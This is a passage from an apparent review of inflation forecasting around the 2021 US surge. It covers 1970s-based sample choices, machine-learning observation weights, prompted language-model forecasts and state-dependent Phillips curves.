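| Time-varying parameters | 1.73 | 5.20 | 5.3 |
| Machine-learning average | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.2 |

More sophisticated models did no better than the plain one. The time-varying model did worst because the falling prices of 2020 moved its coefficients in the wrong direction. In *Cutting-Edge Methods Did Not Improve Inflation Forecasting during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Lusompa and Sattiraju also found no benefit from more sophisticated methods. All four methods that used data from the 1970s came much closer to actual inflation for 2021 as a whole.

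Stevanović concludes that the composition of the sample, rather than the form of the model, was the main cause of the failure. The results for 2021 are consistent with that explanation, but one would expect similar results from any method that raised the forecast by three or four points in a year when inflation turned out to be high.

### Offsetting errors, hindsight and the test on 1979

The intercept correction is almost exactly right for the year, largely because its monthly errors cancel. It was 4.9 points too high in August and 6.9 points too low in October, and its average monthly error is only about a fifth smaller than the uncorrected model's. Refitting the model gave a less accurate annual figure than the intercept correction but more accurate monthly forecasts. Stevanović defends the annual average as the figure that mattered to policymakers, who needed to know whether 2021 would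 be a year of high inflation. On that view, the difference between 6.19 and 6.83 per cent should not matter much either.

Hindsight is a more serious concern. He lists rising oil prices, loose monetary and fiscal policy and the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure as signs in December 2020 that the 1970s were the right comparison. The New York Fed did not publish that index until January 2022, although forecasters could already see many of the shipping costs and delivery times that go into it. He also reports that in May 2021 he made a forecast based on the 1970s that was far above any other available at the time. That is good evidence that a forecaster could draw the comparison early, but monthly inflation had already passed 6 per cent by then.

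In December 2020 the economy was also recovering from a deep recession, so 2008–2009 was another possible precedent. Stevanović rejects that comparison because inflation fell in 2008–2009. Yet he and two co-authors had recently used the financial crisis as a guide to forecast the 2020 recession and recovery.

To check whether his dates were just lucky, he refitted the model to 56 windows, starting between 1970 and 1977 and ending between 1978 and 1984. In 34 of them, the forecast for 2021 was between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent, so the exact dates are not decisive. But every window includes 1977 and 1978, so the check does not test the choice of decade.

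The intercept correction depends more on the starting date. Starting points between September 1977 and April 1979 give forecasts of 6 to 8 per cent. Starting points in 1974 and 1975 give forecasts below zero, because inflation was falling after the first oil shock. A forecaster who had correctly chosen the 1970s could therefore still have predicted falling prices for 2021.

The refitted model's forecast is also fragile. Estimated on the same window, 1973–1980, the model forecasts 6.19 per cent in one computer program and 7.69 per cent in another. Stevanović attributes the difference to how the programs search for the best fit. When ρ is near 1, small changes in it have large effects on the long-run rate. With the same intercept, raising ρ from 0.90 to 0.92 raises that rate from 8.3 to 10.4 per cent, and eight years of data cannot distinguish between those two values of ρ.

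He also repeated the exercise for eight other price indices. The refitted model came closest for five of them, including core CPI, where it forecast 5.31 per cent and the outcome was 5.34. Kernel weighting forecast only 2.21 per cent for core CPI, almost the same as the full-sample model's 2.18. This weakens the claim that the data can pick out the 1970s without a forecaster's judgement, because the oil price was a useful guide for headline inflation but not for the measure that excludes energy. The Markov-switching model overpredicted PCE inflation, forecasting 11.24 per cent when the outcome was 5.96.

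In his best check, Stevanović forecast 1979 inflation as if from December 1978, using the first oil shock as a guide. Inflation averaged 12.45 per cent that year. The intercept correction gave 12.92 per cent, the model refitted to 1973–1975 gave 9.08, kernel weighting gave 7.71 and the ordinary model, fitted to 1960–1978, gave 8.00. The intercept correction therefore worked again for the year as a whole, though it forecast 4.3 per cent for July and 25.8 per cent for August.

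The ordinary model's failure in 1979 does not fit his explanation well. Almost a third of its sample came from 1973–1978 and none from the Great Moderation, yet its forecast missed by 4.45 points, more than in 2021. A shortage of inflationary months therefore cannot be the main reason. There was a second oil shock, which a model that uses only past inflation could not predict. The intercept correction succeeded because it added the shocks of 1973 to the forecast, in effect assuming that equally bad shocks would occur again.

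### Missing variables and slow revisions

If unforeseen shocks were a large part of the problem, better information might have helped more than a different sample. Reis (2026), in *Why did inflation rise and fall in 2021-24?*, compared several indicators with their values in January 2020, scaling each change by its usual size over the previous decade. Households' expected inflation was unusually high from the start of 2021. Industrial production and long-term interest rates did not signal the rise in inflation, and unemployment suggested that inflation would be low.

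Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, find that a Phillips curve with supply shocks and the short-run expectations of households and firms can explain much of both the rise and the fall in inflation. In this model, the labour market plays a much smaller direct role. In their account, a forecaster needed the right expectations series more than a sample weighted towards the 1970s.

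These explanations use data that arrived during the surge, which Stevanović's forecasts did not have. Coibion and Gorodnichenko attribute most of the movement in expectations to petrol and other commodity prices, which a forecaster in December 2020 would have had to predict. The explanations show what a better model should contain, but not that it would have forecast 2021 inflation a year ahead.

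The International Monetary Fund's errors point to supply as well. Koch and Noureldin (2023), in *How We Missed the Inflation Surge*, found that its forecasts of headline inflation one quarter ahead were on average 1.8 percentage points too low between early 2021 and the third quarter of 2022. For core inflation in 2021, errors tended to be larger in countries where the recovery was unexpectedly strong, demand put pressure on supply chains, spending shifted from services to goods, or the labour market was tight. Errors were also larger in advanced economies that had announced larger fiscal packages in 2020, though this result depends on Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. In a shorter article, *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge*, Koch and Noureldin (2023) judge that forecasters went wrong more by misjudging supply constraints than by underestimating the effect of fiscal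 policy on economic activity.

Koch and Noureldin also tested whether the IMF revised its forecasts fast enough. For each country they estimated

error = a + b·(latest revision) + e

If forecasters use new information fully, a revision should not predict the error that remains, and b should be zero. A positive b means that forecasters revised in the right direction but by too little. The estimate of b was positive and statistically significant in 21 of 54 economies, and countries with a larger b also had larger errors during the surge. Part of this may be bad luck, since a run of shocks in the same direction makes even sensible revisions look too small.

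Long samples make a model slow to adjust in the same way, because a few new months of data barely change estimates based on more than 700 earlier months. When Stevanović refitted his full-sample model with each month's new data, its forecasts for the rest of 2021 never rose much above 5 per cent, even in September.

### The cost of expecting another 1970s

Stevanović tested his corrections on two years, both with surging inflation, but his parameter estimates give an idea of how they would perform in a calm year. With inflation steady at 2 per cent and the term for last month's error left out, the full-sample model forecasts an average of 2.9 per cent for the next twelve months, the model fitted to 1973–1980 forecasts 4.9 per cent, and the kernel version forecasts 6.3 per cent.

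Switching from the full sample to 1973–1980 reduces the squared error for 2021 from 11.6 to 0.5, but raises it from 0.7 to 8.5 in a steady year with 2 per cent inflation. If these are the only two possibilities, the switch lowers the expected squared error only when the forecaster puts the chance of a year like 2021 above about 41 per cent. Few forecasters would have put it that high in December 2020. A forecaster who thought the chance was 20 per cent should have moved the forecast part of the way towards the 1973–1980 one, and the error would still have been large.

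Stevanović proposes using data from the 1970s only when current conditions resemble that decade. How much this harms forecasts depends on how often the warning signs appear without a surge in inflation. Supply disruptions do not always lead to high inflation. Peneva and colleagues note that the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami had only a small, brief effect on US inflation.

Household surveys provide some evidence on the drawbacks of a high starting point, because some respondents remember the 1970s. In the New York Fed's survey in February 2021, the median respondent over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 per cent over the next year, while the median respondent under 40 expected 3.0 per cent. The gap reached nearly 2 percentage points by mid-2021 and had almost disappeared by 2024. Stevanović interprets this as the human counterpart of his statistical results, and found a similar gap when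 he asked language models to forecast as older or younger economists. However, age groups also differ in what they buy and how closely they follow prices, and older respondents already expected higher inflation before the pandemic.

The Chicago Fed compared households of all ages with professional forecasters, using each group's average error in forecasting CPI inflation a year ahead, in percentage points:

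| | June 2013–February 2019 | April 2020–December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, Michigan survey | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households, New York Fed survey | 1.83 | 2.55 |

Before the pandemic, households overpredicted inflation by an average of 1.11 percentage points in the Michigan survey and 1.74 points in the New York Fed's. Their forecasts were relatively accurate during the surge, but professionals still had the smallest average error over the whole period. This upward bias does not explain all of the households' success in the surge. When the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error from its later forecasts, the households' errors were about 2.5 points and the professionals' were 3.0. Household expectations had also started to rise in early 2020, while professional forecasts fell.

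Parameters from the 1970s would have made forecasts less accurate once inflation peaked. Starting from inflation of 9 per cent, the model fitted to 1973–1980 forecasts an average of about 8.7 per cent over the following year, because its long-run rate is 8.3 per cent. The Board's staff had kept their estimate of underlying inflation close to 2 per cent throughout. In July 2022 they forecast that PCE inflation would fall by 4.9 percentage points by the end of 2024, with unemployment rising by only 0.8 percentage points, which was close to what happened. The assumption of a stable trend that gave them this forecast had also contributed to their errors while inflation was rising.

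## Which past episodes machine-learning forecasts draw on

Stevanović chose the 1970s by hand. Machine-learning models make a comparable selection every time they produce a forecast, although their usual output does not show it. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, show how to recover the selection. They write each forecast as a weighted sum of the inflation rates in the estimation sample:

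ŷ = Σ w(i)·y(i)

Here y(i) is inflation in past quarter i and w(i) is its weight in this one forecast. A modeller can use the weights to calculate how much of a forecast comes from 1973–1980 or from 2008–2009. This is one of the most direct tests of whether a model is tuned to crises or to calm periods.

### The weights in a ridge regression

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes it usable even when there are more predictors than quarters. Let X be a table with one row for each past quarter and one column for each predictor, and let y be the list of inflation rates that followed. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimize

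Σ [y(i) − x(i)·β]² + λ·Σ β(p)²

where x(i) is row i of the table and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is β = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y, where I is the identity matrix. For a new quarter with predictors x*, the forecast is therefore

ŷ = x*·β = x*(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′·y

Everything in front of y is a row of numbers, one per past quarter, and these are the weights. A second form makes them easier to interpret. Since (X′X + λI)X′ and X′(XX′ + λI) both equal X′XX′ + λX′, the weights are also

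w = x*X′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹

The first part, x*X′, gives each past quarter a similarity score, which is high when its predictors resemble today's and negative when they are the opposite. The second part adjusts for how similar past quarters are to one another, so that near-identical quarters share their weight. A larger λ shrinks all the weights towards zero.

With a single predictor and no intercept the formula reduces to

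w(i) = x*·x(i) / [Σ x(s)² + λ]

In the earlier example, the economy is tight in every quarter, with a gap of 1 in the 100 calm quarters and 4 in the 8 crisis quarters. If λ is zero and today's gap is 1, each crisis quarter has a weight of 4/228 and each calm quarter 1/228. The model forecasts that tightness will add 0.38 points to inflation, of which 0.34 come from the crisis quarters. If today's gap is −1, every weight changes sign and the forecast is −0.38. The model then predicts low inflation in a slack economy by putting negative weights on quarters from a tight, inflationary crisis.

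In this one-variable model, the crisis accounts for 88 per cent of every forecast, whatever the current gap. The shares from different past episodes can change from one forecast to the next only if the model has more predictors or is nonlinear.

### Forests and neural networks

A regression tree sorts past quarters into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions such as whether unemployment was below 5 per cent. Its forecast is average inflation in the leaf where today's data fall. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of such trees, each grown on a different part of the data, so its forecast is a weighted average of past inflation. In each tree, a past quarter's weight is 1 divided by the leaf size if it shares today's leaf, and zero otherwise. Its weight in the forest is the average over all the trees. If the second quarter of 1979 shares today's leaf in 100 of 500 trees,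 and each of those leaves contains five quarters, its weight is (100/500) × (1/5) = 0.04.

These weights are never negative and always sum to one, so a random forest can't forecast inflation above the highest rate in its sample or below the lowest. A forest grown only on data from the Great Moderation therefore could not have forecast the surge.

Neural networks require an extra step. A network passes the predictors through several layers of nonlinear transformations, and in most forecasting networks the last layer is an ordinary linear equation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the outputs of the second-to-last layer as predictors in a ridge regression. They choose λ so that this regression reproduces the network's forecasts, with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and then apply the ridge formula for the weights. Boosted trees add many small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining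 errors, and need a longer recursive calculation.

Each quarter's weight is calculated with the fitted model held fixed, so it does not measure how the forecast would change if that quarter were left out of the sample. Dropping the 1970s, for example, would also change the splits in the trees, the layers of the network and the tuning settings. Measuring the full effect requires refitting the models without those years.

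### Concentration, short position, leverage and turnover

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues borrow four summary measures from the analysis of investment portfolios:

- Forecast concentration is the share of total absolute weight that falls on the 5 per cent of quarters with the largest weights. If every quarter had the same weight, it would be 5 per cent, and the forecast would simply be mean inflation.
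- The short position is the sum of the negative weights. It measures how far a forecast depends on assuming that opposite conditions have opposite effects.
- Forecast leverage is the sum of all the weights. Above one, the model amplifies past experience, and below one it dampens it. This is a property of a whole forecast, unlike the leverage of a single quarter in an estimate.
- Turnover adds up the absolute changes in the weights from each forecast to the next.

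Seven models, fitted to US data from the second quarter of 1961 to the end of 2019, forecast CPI inflation one quarter ahead until early 2024 with their parameters kept fixed. One of the two neural networks has a Phillips curve as its last layer, with separate parts for expectations, slack and commodity prices. Kernel ridge regression is a nonlinear version of ridge regression that uses a different measure of similarity between observations. The factor regression condenses the predictors into four common factors.

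| Model | Concentration, 2020Q3 | Concentration, 2021Q1 | Concentration, 2022Q2 | Short position, 2020Q3 | Forecast leverage, 2020Q3 | Turnover, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% | 15% | 33% | 0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Boosted trees | 49% | 18% | 36% | 0 | 1.00 | 13 |
| Neural network | 35% | 19% | 21% | −0.13 | 3.18 | 16 |
| Phillips curve network | 18% | 13% | 14% | −2.41 | 0.43 | 27 |
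| Kernel ridge | 22% | 19% | 15% | −2.42 | 0.99 | 90 |
| Ridge regression | 16% | 17% | 13% | −5.27 | 1.00 | 98 |
| Factor regression | 16% | 18% | 16% | −18.78 | 1.00 | 265 |

### From the financial crisis to the 1970s

Inflation in the third quarter of 2020 was 4.5 per cent at an annual rate. Every model forecast less, some as low as −5 per cent, because of the weights they gave to past quarters. Activity had collapsed and oil and share prices had plunged, so the closest match in the sample was the financial crisis, especially the fourth quarter of 2008, when prices fell. The plain neural network put its largest weight, over 20 per cent, on the first quarter of 2009 and nearly 10 per cent on the last quarter of 2001. Its forecast leverage of 3.18 magnified the result.

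Ridge regression and the Phillips curve network also mistakenly gave large negative weights to the second inflation surge of the 1970s, which amounts to treating early 2020 as the opposite of that surge. This pushed their forecasts further down. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that an analyst who had seen these weights could have removed the implausible comparisons by hand, which would have lifted both forecasts out of deflation.

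The financial crisis had been a useful precedent one quarter before it became misleading. Boosted trees forecast the earlier quarter's fall in inflation very accurately, with most of the weight on late 2008, early 2009 and early 2015.

In early 2021 the models' forecasts differed. Inflation in the first quarter was 4 per cent. Several models spread their weights so evenly that they forecast roughly the sample mean of 3.6 per cent, which happened to be close to the actual rate. Ridge regression drew on the 2010s and forecast a rate near 2 per cent. Kernel ridge regression put extra weight on 1974–1986 and forecast too high a rate. The Phillips curve network gave the most weight to the second quarter of 1979, but also gave considerable weight to the years after 2009.

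A quarter later, the Phillips curve network drew on both inflation surges of the 1970s and forecast inflation of 5 per cent. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call this accurate, but the monthly CPI figures in Stevanović's paper imply a rate of about 7 per cent for that quarter, so the forecast was too low, though closer than most. The plain neural network gave the 1970s almost no weight and missed by 7.5 percentage points.

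When forecasting the peak in the second quarter of 2022, every model the paper discusses in detail except ridge regression drew heavily on the 1970s. The boosted trees and the plain network gave the most weight to the third quarter of 1973 and the fourth quarter of 1978, when the two oil shocks were beginning. The other two nonlinear models gave the most weight to dates a few quarters later in each episode. But this forecast used data up to early 2022, when inflation had been high for a year, so finding the right precedent by then was much less useful than finding it in December 2020.

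An early match with the 1970s made little difference to accuracy. From 2021 to early 2024, the Phillips curve network's root mean squared error was 10 per cent lower than that of a simple autoregression. Kernel ridge regression's error was 3 per cent lower, and that of boosted trees, which had shown no such match in early 2021, was 1 per cent lower. The other four models were less accurate than the autoregression. The comparison covers only 13 quarters, so even the 10 per cent gain could be due to chance.

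### Measuring a model's dependence on crises

A reader with the weights can put a number on a model's dependence on crises. First fix the list of crisis quarters, before looking at any forecast. Then calculate two quantities:

K = Σ(crisis) |w(i)| / Σ |w(i)|

C = Σ(crisis) w(i)·[y(i) − ȳ]

K is the crisis quarters' share of the total absolute weight. When the weights sum to one, C is how many percentage points those quarters move the forecast away from mean inflation, ȳ.

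The years 1973–1980 supply 32 of the 235 quarters in the sample, so K is 14 per cent when all quarters have equal weight. A good model should have a low K in 2015 and a high one in 2021. A model tuned to the 1973–1980 crisis would have a K well above 14 per cent even in calm quarters, while one tuned to calm periods would stay near or below that level even when a new surge was starting.

Suppose inflation averaged 9 per cent in 1973–1980. A sample mean of 3.6 per cent then implies an average of about 2.7 per cent in the other quarters. If all weights are positive, sum to one and are spread evenly within each group, the forecast is about 5¼ per cent when K, the share of weight on 1973–1980, is 40 per cent. A forecast of 7 per cent requires a K of 68 per cent. A random forest could therefore have forecast the inflation of 2021 only by putting about two-thirds of its weight on a seventh of its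 sample, or by concentrating its weight on the quarters of the 1970s with the highest inflation.

K is harder to interpret for models with large short positions. In the ridge forecast for the third quarter of 2020, the negative weights sum to −5.27 and the positive ones to 6.27, for a total of 1. Because much of the weight cancels out, a crisis can have a large share of the absolute weight but barely move the forecast. C is more informative in such cases. The linear models also have high turnover. Their weights changed so much between consecutive quarters that explaining any one forecast by historical precedents may be fragile. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026), in slides with the same title as their paper, list confidence bands for the weights as future work.

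So for most of these models, the answer to the tuning question changes from quarter to quarter. In mid-2020, the random forest put about half of its weight on a few quarters. Six months later, with the same parameters, it spread its weight widely.

### Random forests since the pandemic

Much of the reputation of random forests in this field comes from *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2019), which compared many methods on US data and found that the random forest "dominates all other models". The paper attributed this partly to the way the method selects variables and partly to possible nonlinear relationships. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021), also from before the inflation surge, was more guarded. It found simple benchmarks for US CPI inflation hard to beat in a test that began in 2011 and left out the turmoil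 around the two recessions.

Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the comparison by Medeiros and colleagues and confirmed its main results on the original data. They also added more methods, included Canada and the United Kingdom, and moved the end of the US sample from January 2016 to October 2022. In this larger comparison, other methods were competitive with the random forest and often more accurate. The random forest's forecasts for 2020–2022 were disappointing, while a stochastic volatility model and some forms of boosting did better.

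The results of Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fit this pattern. From 2020 to early 2024, the random forest's error was only 2 per cent lower than the autoregression's, while the boosted trees' error was 20 per cent lower. From 2021 on, the forest's error was 4 per cent higher than the autoregression's. The forest's non-negative weights partly explain its weak performance, since its forecast falls back towards the sample mean when no past episode is a close match. They cannot fully explain it, because the boosted trees also had almost no negative weights.

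Beck and Wolf (2025), in *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, modify the random forest by giving its trees unequal and sometimes negative weights. Past quarters can then have negative weights too, so the forecast can in principle go beyond the range of past inflation. This removes a limitation when inflation surges, but it brings back the risk that negatively weighted quarters mislead the forecast, as they did with ridge regression in 2020.

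Evidence from other countries is more favourable. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), the random forest had the best average rank, and its root mean squared error fell from 1.21 before the pandemic to 0.92 after it began. *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (2023) found that a random forest using detailed price components did well in Brazil at intermediate and longer horizons, and that model forecasts tended to beat surveys during the pandemic. In *Inflation in Croatia*, no model was best throughout, though tree-based models did best under some conditions. Brazil and India had both had inflation of around 10 per cent within the previous decade, so a random forest may have had recent high-inflation months to draw on there, whereas the most recent ones in the United States were forty years old.

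### A trend model that learned from 2021

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues estimated their models on data ending in 2019, so the models could not learn from the inflation surge that followed. In the European Central Bank working paper *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) tested a model that could learn from it. The model resembles Stock and Watson's trend model, but neural networks calculate the trend's monthly change from 122 US economic indicators instead of leaving it to unexplained shocks.

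Montes-Galdón estimates two versions of the trend: a current trend that fits inflation today, and a forward-looking trend that best predicts inflation over the next year. In estimates using data from 1970 to 2025, both trends rose to around 7 per cent after the pandemic. The forward-looking trend peaked in March 2021, more than a year before inflation did, partly because the estimate uses data from the whole surge.

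In a more informative real-time test, Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. In early 2021 the forward-looking trend was close to 4 per cent, while professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.0 per cent over the next year. Inflation over that year was 7.3 per cent. Over the whole test, the model forecast inflation more accurately than Stock and Watson's model and a random walk, and about as accurately as an autoregression.

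Professional forecasters predicted the fall in inflation better than the model did. The 2021 data had led the model to predict rising inflation when the labour market was tight, but that link was weaker in 2022. The model's real-time trend came down only when monthly inflation did. Although the model was estimated on half a century of data, a few months of the surge changed its forecasts, and the change later made them less accurate.

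The model's Shapley values divide a change in the trend among the indicators behind it, whereas observation weights divide a forecast among past quarters. Employment-related indicators account for 41 to 52 per cent of the current trend's rise. The explanation for the forward-looking trend is less certain than the forecast, because one network design attributes the trend mainly to activity and the labour market and another to money and credit.

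### A flexible Phillips curve for an oil shortage

Some questions about a crisis have few precedents in any sample. Baumeister, Clark and Huber (2026), in *Fueling Inflation Risks*, ask what would happen to US inflation if the closure of the Strait of Hormuz drained the world's oil stocks. In their scenario, stocks fall to a record low by the end of June 2026, stay there for a year and then recover halfway to their pre-war level. A model of the oil market turns this path into a range of oil prices, and a set of Phillips curves turns the oil prices into inflation:

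π(t+h) = f[z(t), Δp(t+h)] + e(t+h)

Here π(t+h) is twelve-month inflation h months ahead, Δp is the change in the real oil price over the year to that month, and z contains current inflation, the output gap, household expectations, financial conditions, geopolitical risk and consumer sentiment. Energy, food and core prices have separate equations. The function f is a sum of many small regression trees, so the effect of an oil price rise can depend on its size and on the state of the economy without the modeller specifying how.

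In the median outcome, headline PCE inflation peaks near 4.8 per cent in December 2026 and core inflation peaks at around 4 per cent. Two years after the start of the war, the probability that inflation is above 2 per cent is 86 per cent for headline and 97 per cent for core. Baumeister and colleagues stress that this is a scenario for managing risks, not a forecast, and that it is built on information from February 2026. The scenario's median for headline inflation in November 2026 is 3.7 per cent, close to the 3.8 per cent recorded for October. However, the oil price in October was $125 a barrel, compared with $140 in the scenario.

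The data for the inflation equations start in January 1978, when the household survey begins, so they include the second oil shock of the 1970s but not the first. Trees also respond identically to all values beyond their outermost split. The estimated effect of a doubling in the oil price therefore depends heavily on the few periods since 1978 with rises of that size, however flexible the function is.

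### Language models with an assigned past

A language model's training text contains accounts of past inflation episodes, but the modeller cannot easily measure how much each one influences a forecast. Stevanović instead tried to change that influence through the prompt. He asked two models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, to forecast US inflation in 2021 as one of three economists. The experienced one had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and stagflation. The young one had started in the mid-2000s and knew the Great Moderation and the financial crisis. The neutral one had no biography.

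All three received the same instructions and the same data, as published in January, April, July or October 2021. Five runs for each combination of model, economist and date gave 120 forecast paths. Stevanović expected the experienced economist to forecast higher inflation, and the gap to narrow as 2021 data arrived.

The obvious difficulty is that both models had read about the surge. Stevanović calls this training leakage. Let μ be the average forecast that a given economist would make without it, and L the amount by which it moves that forecast. His identifying assumption is that L is the same for every economist, so that it disappears from the difference between the experienced economist (E) and the young one (Y):

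[μ(E) + L] − [μ(Y) + L] = μ(E) − μ(Y)

L can be large, but it cannot depend on the biography. The first three columns of figures below are Stevanović's, in per cent and percentage points. The last column divides the gap by the share of the year that the models still had to forecast, because the annual average includes months already known.

| Data published in | Experienced | Young | Gap in the 2021 average | Gap over the months still to forecast |
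|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| April 2021 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 1.70 | 2.27 |
| October 2021 | 6.08 | 5.70 | 0.38 | 1.5 |

In both language models, the experienced economist's forecast was higher than the young one's every time, and the neutral one's was in between. In the written explanations, the experienced economist took 25 per cent growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one dismissed it as noise.

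The narrowing of the gap from 1.70 to 0.38 is much weaker evidence, because most of it came from having fewer months left to forecast. By October only three months remained, and the two economists' forecasts for those months were still about 1.5 points apart, as far as they had been in January.

This also weakens the defence of the identifying assumption. The experienced economist's prompt mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, which later articles about 2021 often mention, so it may have led the model to recall more about the surge than the young economist's prompt did. Stevanović replies that such recall would not produce a narrowing gap, but the gap over the remaining months was barely narrower than in January. He also cites the neutral economist's middle position, but that would be expected if one biography simply raised the forecast and the other lowered it. The experiment shows that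 a short biography can move a language model's inflation forecast by more than a point. It does not show whether the biography does so by reweighting history, as experience seems to do in people.

Leakage is a bigger problem for an ordinary back-test, which compares a single forecast with the outcome, because there is no second forecast to subtract and so L does not cancel. A modeller can refit a random forest to data that end in December 2020 but cannot retrain a commercial language model this way, and telling the model to ignore later events does not remove them from its training. A forecast can also be wrong despite leakage. The experienced economist's January forecast was about 3 points too low, but it might have been lower still without leakage. A test free of leakage has to use months after the training text ends, which rules out the whole 2021–2023 surge for any recent language model.

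## Why the slope may depend on the state of the economy

A Phillips curve with a single slope implies that one more point of unemployment always lowers inflation by the same amount. Slack affects prices in two steps. A tight economy raises firms' costs, mainly wages, and firms then pass those costs on to customers. The slope changes if either step is stronger in some conditions than in others. Economists have proposed several reasons why this might happen, and they disagree about whether the condition that matters is how tight the labour market is, how high inflation already is, or how large the latest shock was. Knowing which condition to follow helps forecasters, who will find out too late if they wait for inflation data to show a steeper slope.

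### Repricing when costs jump

Many central-bank models set prices by a rule that the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983. Each quarter a random share of firms can change their prices, and the remaining share θ leave theirs unchanged. Inflation then depends on expected inflation and on marginal cost, with a slope of

κ = (1 − θ)(1 − δθ) / θ

Here δ is the discount factor, the weight a firm gives to next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. The ratio of firms that reprice to firms that don't is (1 − θ)/θ, and 1 − δθ is the weight a repricing firm puts on today's costs. A firm that expects its new price to last for several quarters also considers future costs, so today's costs matter less to it.

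With δ = 0.99 and θ = 0.75, the slope is 0.25 × 0.2575 / 0.75 = 0.086. If θ falls to 0.60, the share of firms that reprice rises only from 25 to 40 per cent, but the slope triples to 0.27 because both factors in the numerator increase and the denominator falls. These shares are realistic. Blanco, Boar and colleagues (2026) report in *The Inflation Accelerator* that about 25 per cent of US consumer prices changed in a typical quarter of low inflation, about 40 per cent in the early 1980s and about 50 per cent after the pandemic. κ measures the response of inflation to marginal cost, so the slope on unemployment also depends on how much unemployment moves marginal cost.

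In Calvo's model θ is fixed, so the curve is a straight line. In menu-cost models, changing a price is costly, so a firm does it only when its current price is far enough from the most profitable one. The share of firms that change their prices therefore depends on the shock.

Suppose that a firm reprices only when its price is at least 10 per cent too high or too low. Before the shock, all prices are within these limits, with most firms near the right price and the number of firms falling steadily to zero at the limits. A sudden 2 per cent rise in costs pushes 2 per cent of firms past the limit, and they raise their prices by 10.7 per cent on average, which adds 0.2 per cent to the price level. A 10 per cent rise in costs pushes half of all firms past the limit, and they raise their prices by 13.3 per cent on average, which adds 6.7 per cent. A shock five times as large therefore has about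 31 times the immediate effect. If a fixed 25 per cent of firms repriced each quarter, the two shocks would add 0.5 and 2.5 per cent in the first quarter.

Actual firms respond to the gap less abruptly. In *Large shocks travel fast*, Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2024) built a model in which the chance of a price change rises gradually with the gap, and fitted it to pre-2022 online food and drink prices in the United States and several European countries. The distribution of price changes shows how strongly firms respond to the gap. Firms that repriced at random would make many tiny changes and a few huge ones, while firms that wait for a large gap make changes of more similar size. The data fit the second pattern in every country.

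Cavallo and colleagues then applied cost shocks of different sizes to the fitted model. A 10 per cent rise in costs made price changes 1.5 times as frequent, and a 15 per cent rise doubled their frequency. For shocks below about 5 per cent, the response was close to proportional. A 20 per cent shock increased repricing by about as much as in 2022–2023. This is encouraging for anyone who has data only from calm periods, because individual firms face large shocks even when the economy as a whole does not. Costs reach prices faster in the model than they did in reality, though.

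*Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes similar behaviour among thousands of Belgian manufacturers. Firms behaved much as in Calvo's model when their prices were within about 10 per cent of the level they wanted. Outside that range, they passed on nearly twice as much of the gap. For Belgian manufacturing as a whole, inflation rose in proportion to costs until costs were growing by around 20 per cent a year, and more than proportionally after that. This threshold is much higher than 5 per cent, but firms have time to reprice along the way when a rise is spread over a year.

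In the model of Blanco and colleagues, higher inflation makes firms change their prices more often. Inflation is roughly the share of prices that change multiplied by the average change. If inflation is 8 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent a quarter, and 37 per cent of prices change each quarter, the average change is 5.4 per cent. Raising the share to 38 per cent adds 0.05 percentage points to quarterly inflation, or 0.2 points at an annual rate. When average inflation is zero, price rises and cuts cancel out, so the same increase in the share adds nothing to inflation.

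Higher inflation also gives firms more reason to change their prices, which raises inflation further. As average inflation goes from 0 to 8 per cent, the slope in the model rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.06. Without this feedback it would reach only 0.03. The slopes are lower than in the simple formula partly because a firm that raises its price sells less and can then produce at lower cost, so it wants a smaller price increase.

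The level of inflation cannot be the only reason firms change prices more often. Inflation was lower after the pandemic than in the early 1980s, yet more prices changed each quarter, and the model does not reproduce this. Blanco and colleagues suspect that shocks to particular industries were responsible, because price cuts also became more common.

Researchers also disagree about how much repricing contributed to the surge. Montag and Villar, who compiled recent US data on repricing, concluded that it played a minor role. Blanco and colleagues reproduced that result but attributed it to the choice of January 2020 as the baseline. In January, an unusually large share of prices change, and by unusually small amounts.

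### Wages that resist cuts

The curve that A. W. Phillips drew in 1958 from British wage data was already strongly bent. As Benigno and Eggertsson recount in *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves*, Phillips argued that wages fall slowly even when unemployment is high because workers are reluctant to accept less than the going wage. When workers are scarce, he argued, employers bid wages up quickly.

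A simple example has five equal groups of workers, whose wages cannot fall. Each year, the wage changes that firms want for the five groups are 2 percentage points below the average desired change, 1 point below, equal to it, 1 point above and 2 points above.

| Average wage change firms want (%) | Average wage change that results (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.2 |

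When firms want to raise wages by 4 per cent on average, a weakening of 1 point reduces wage growth by the full point. When they want to keep wages unchanged on average, the same weakening reduces wage growth by only 0.4 points, because many wages are already at the floor.

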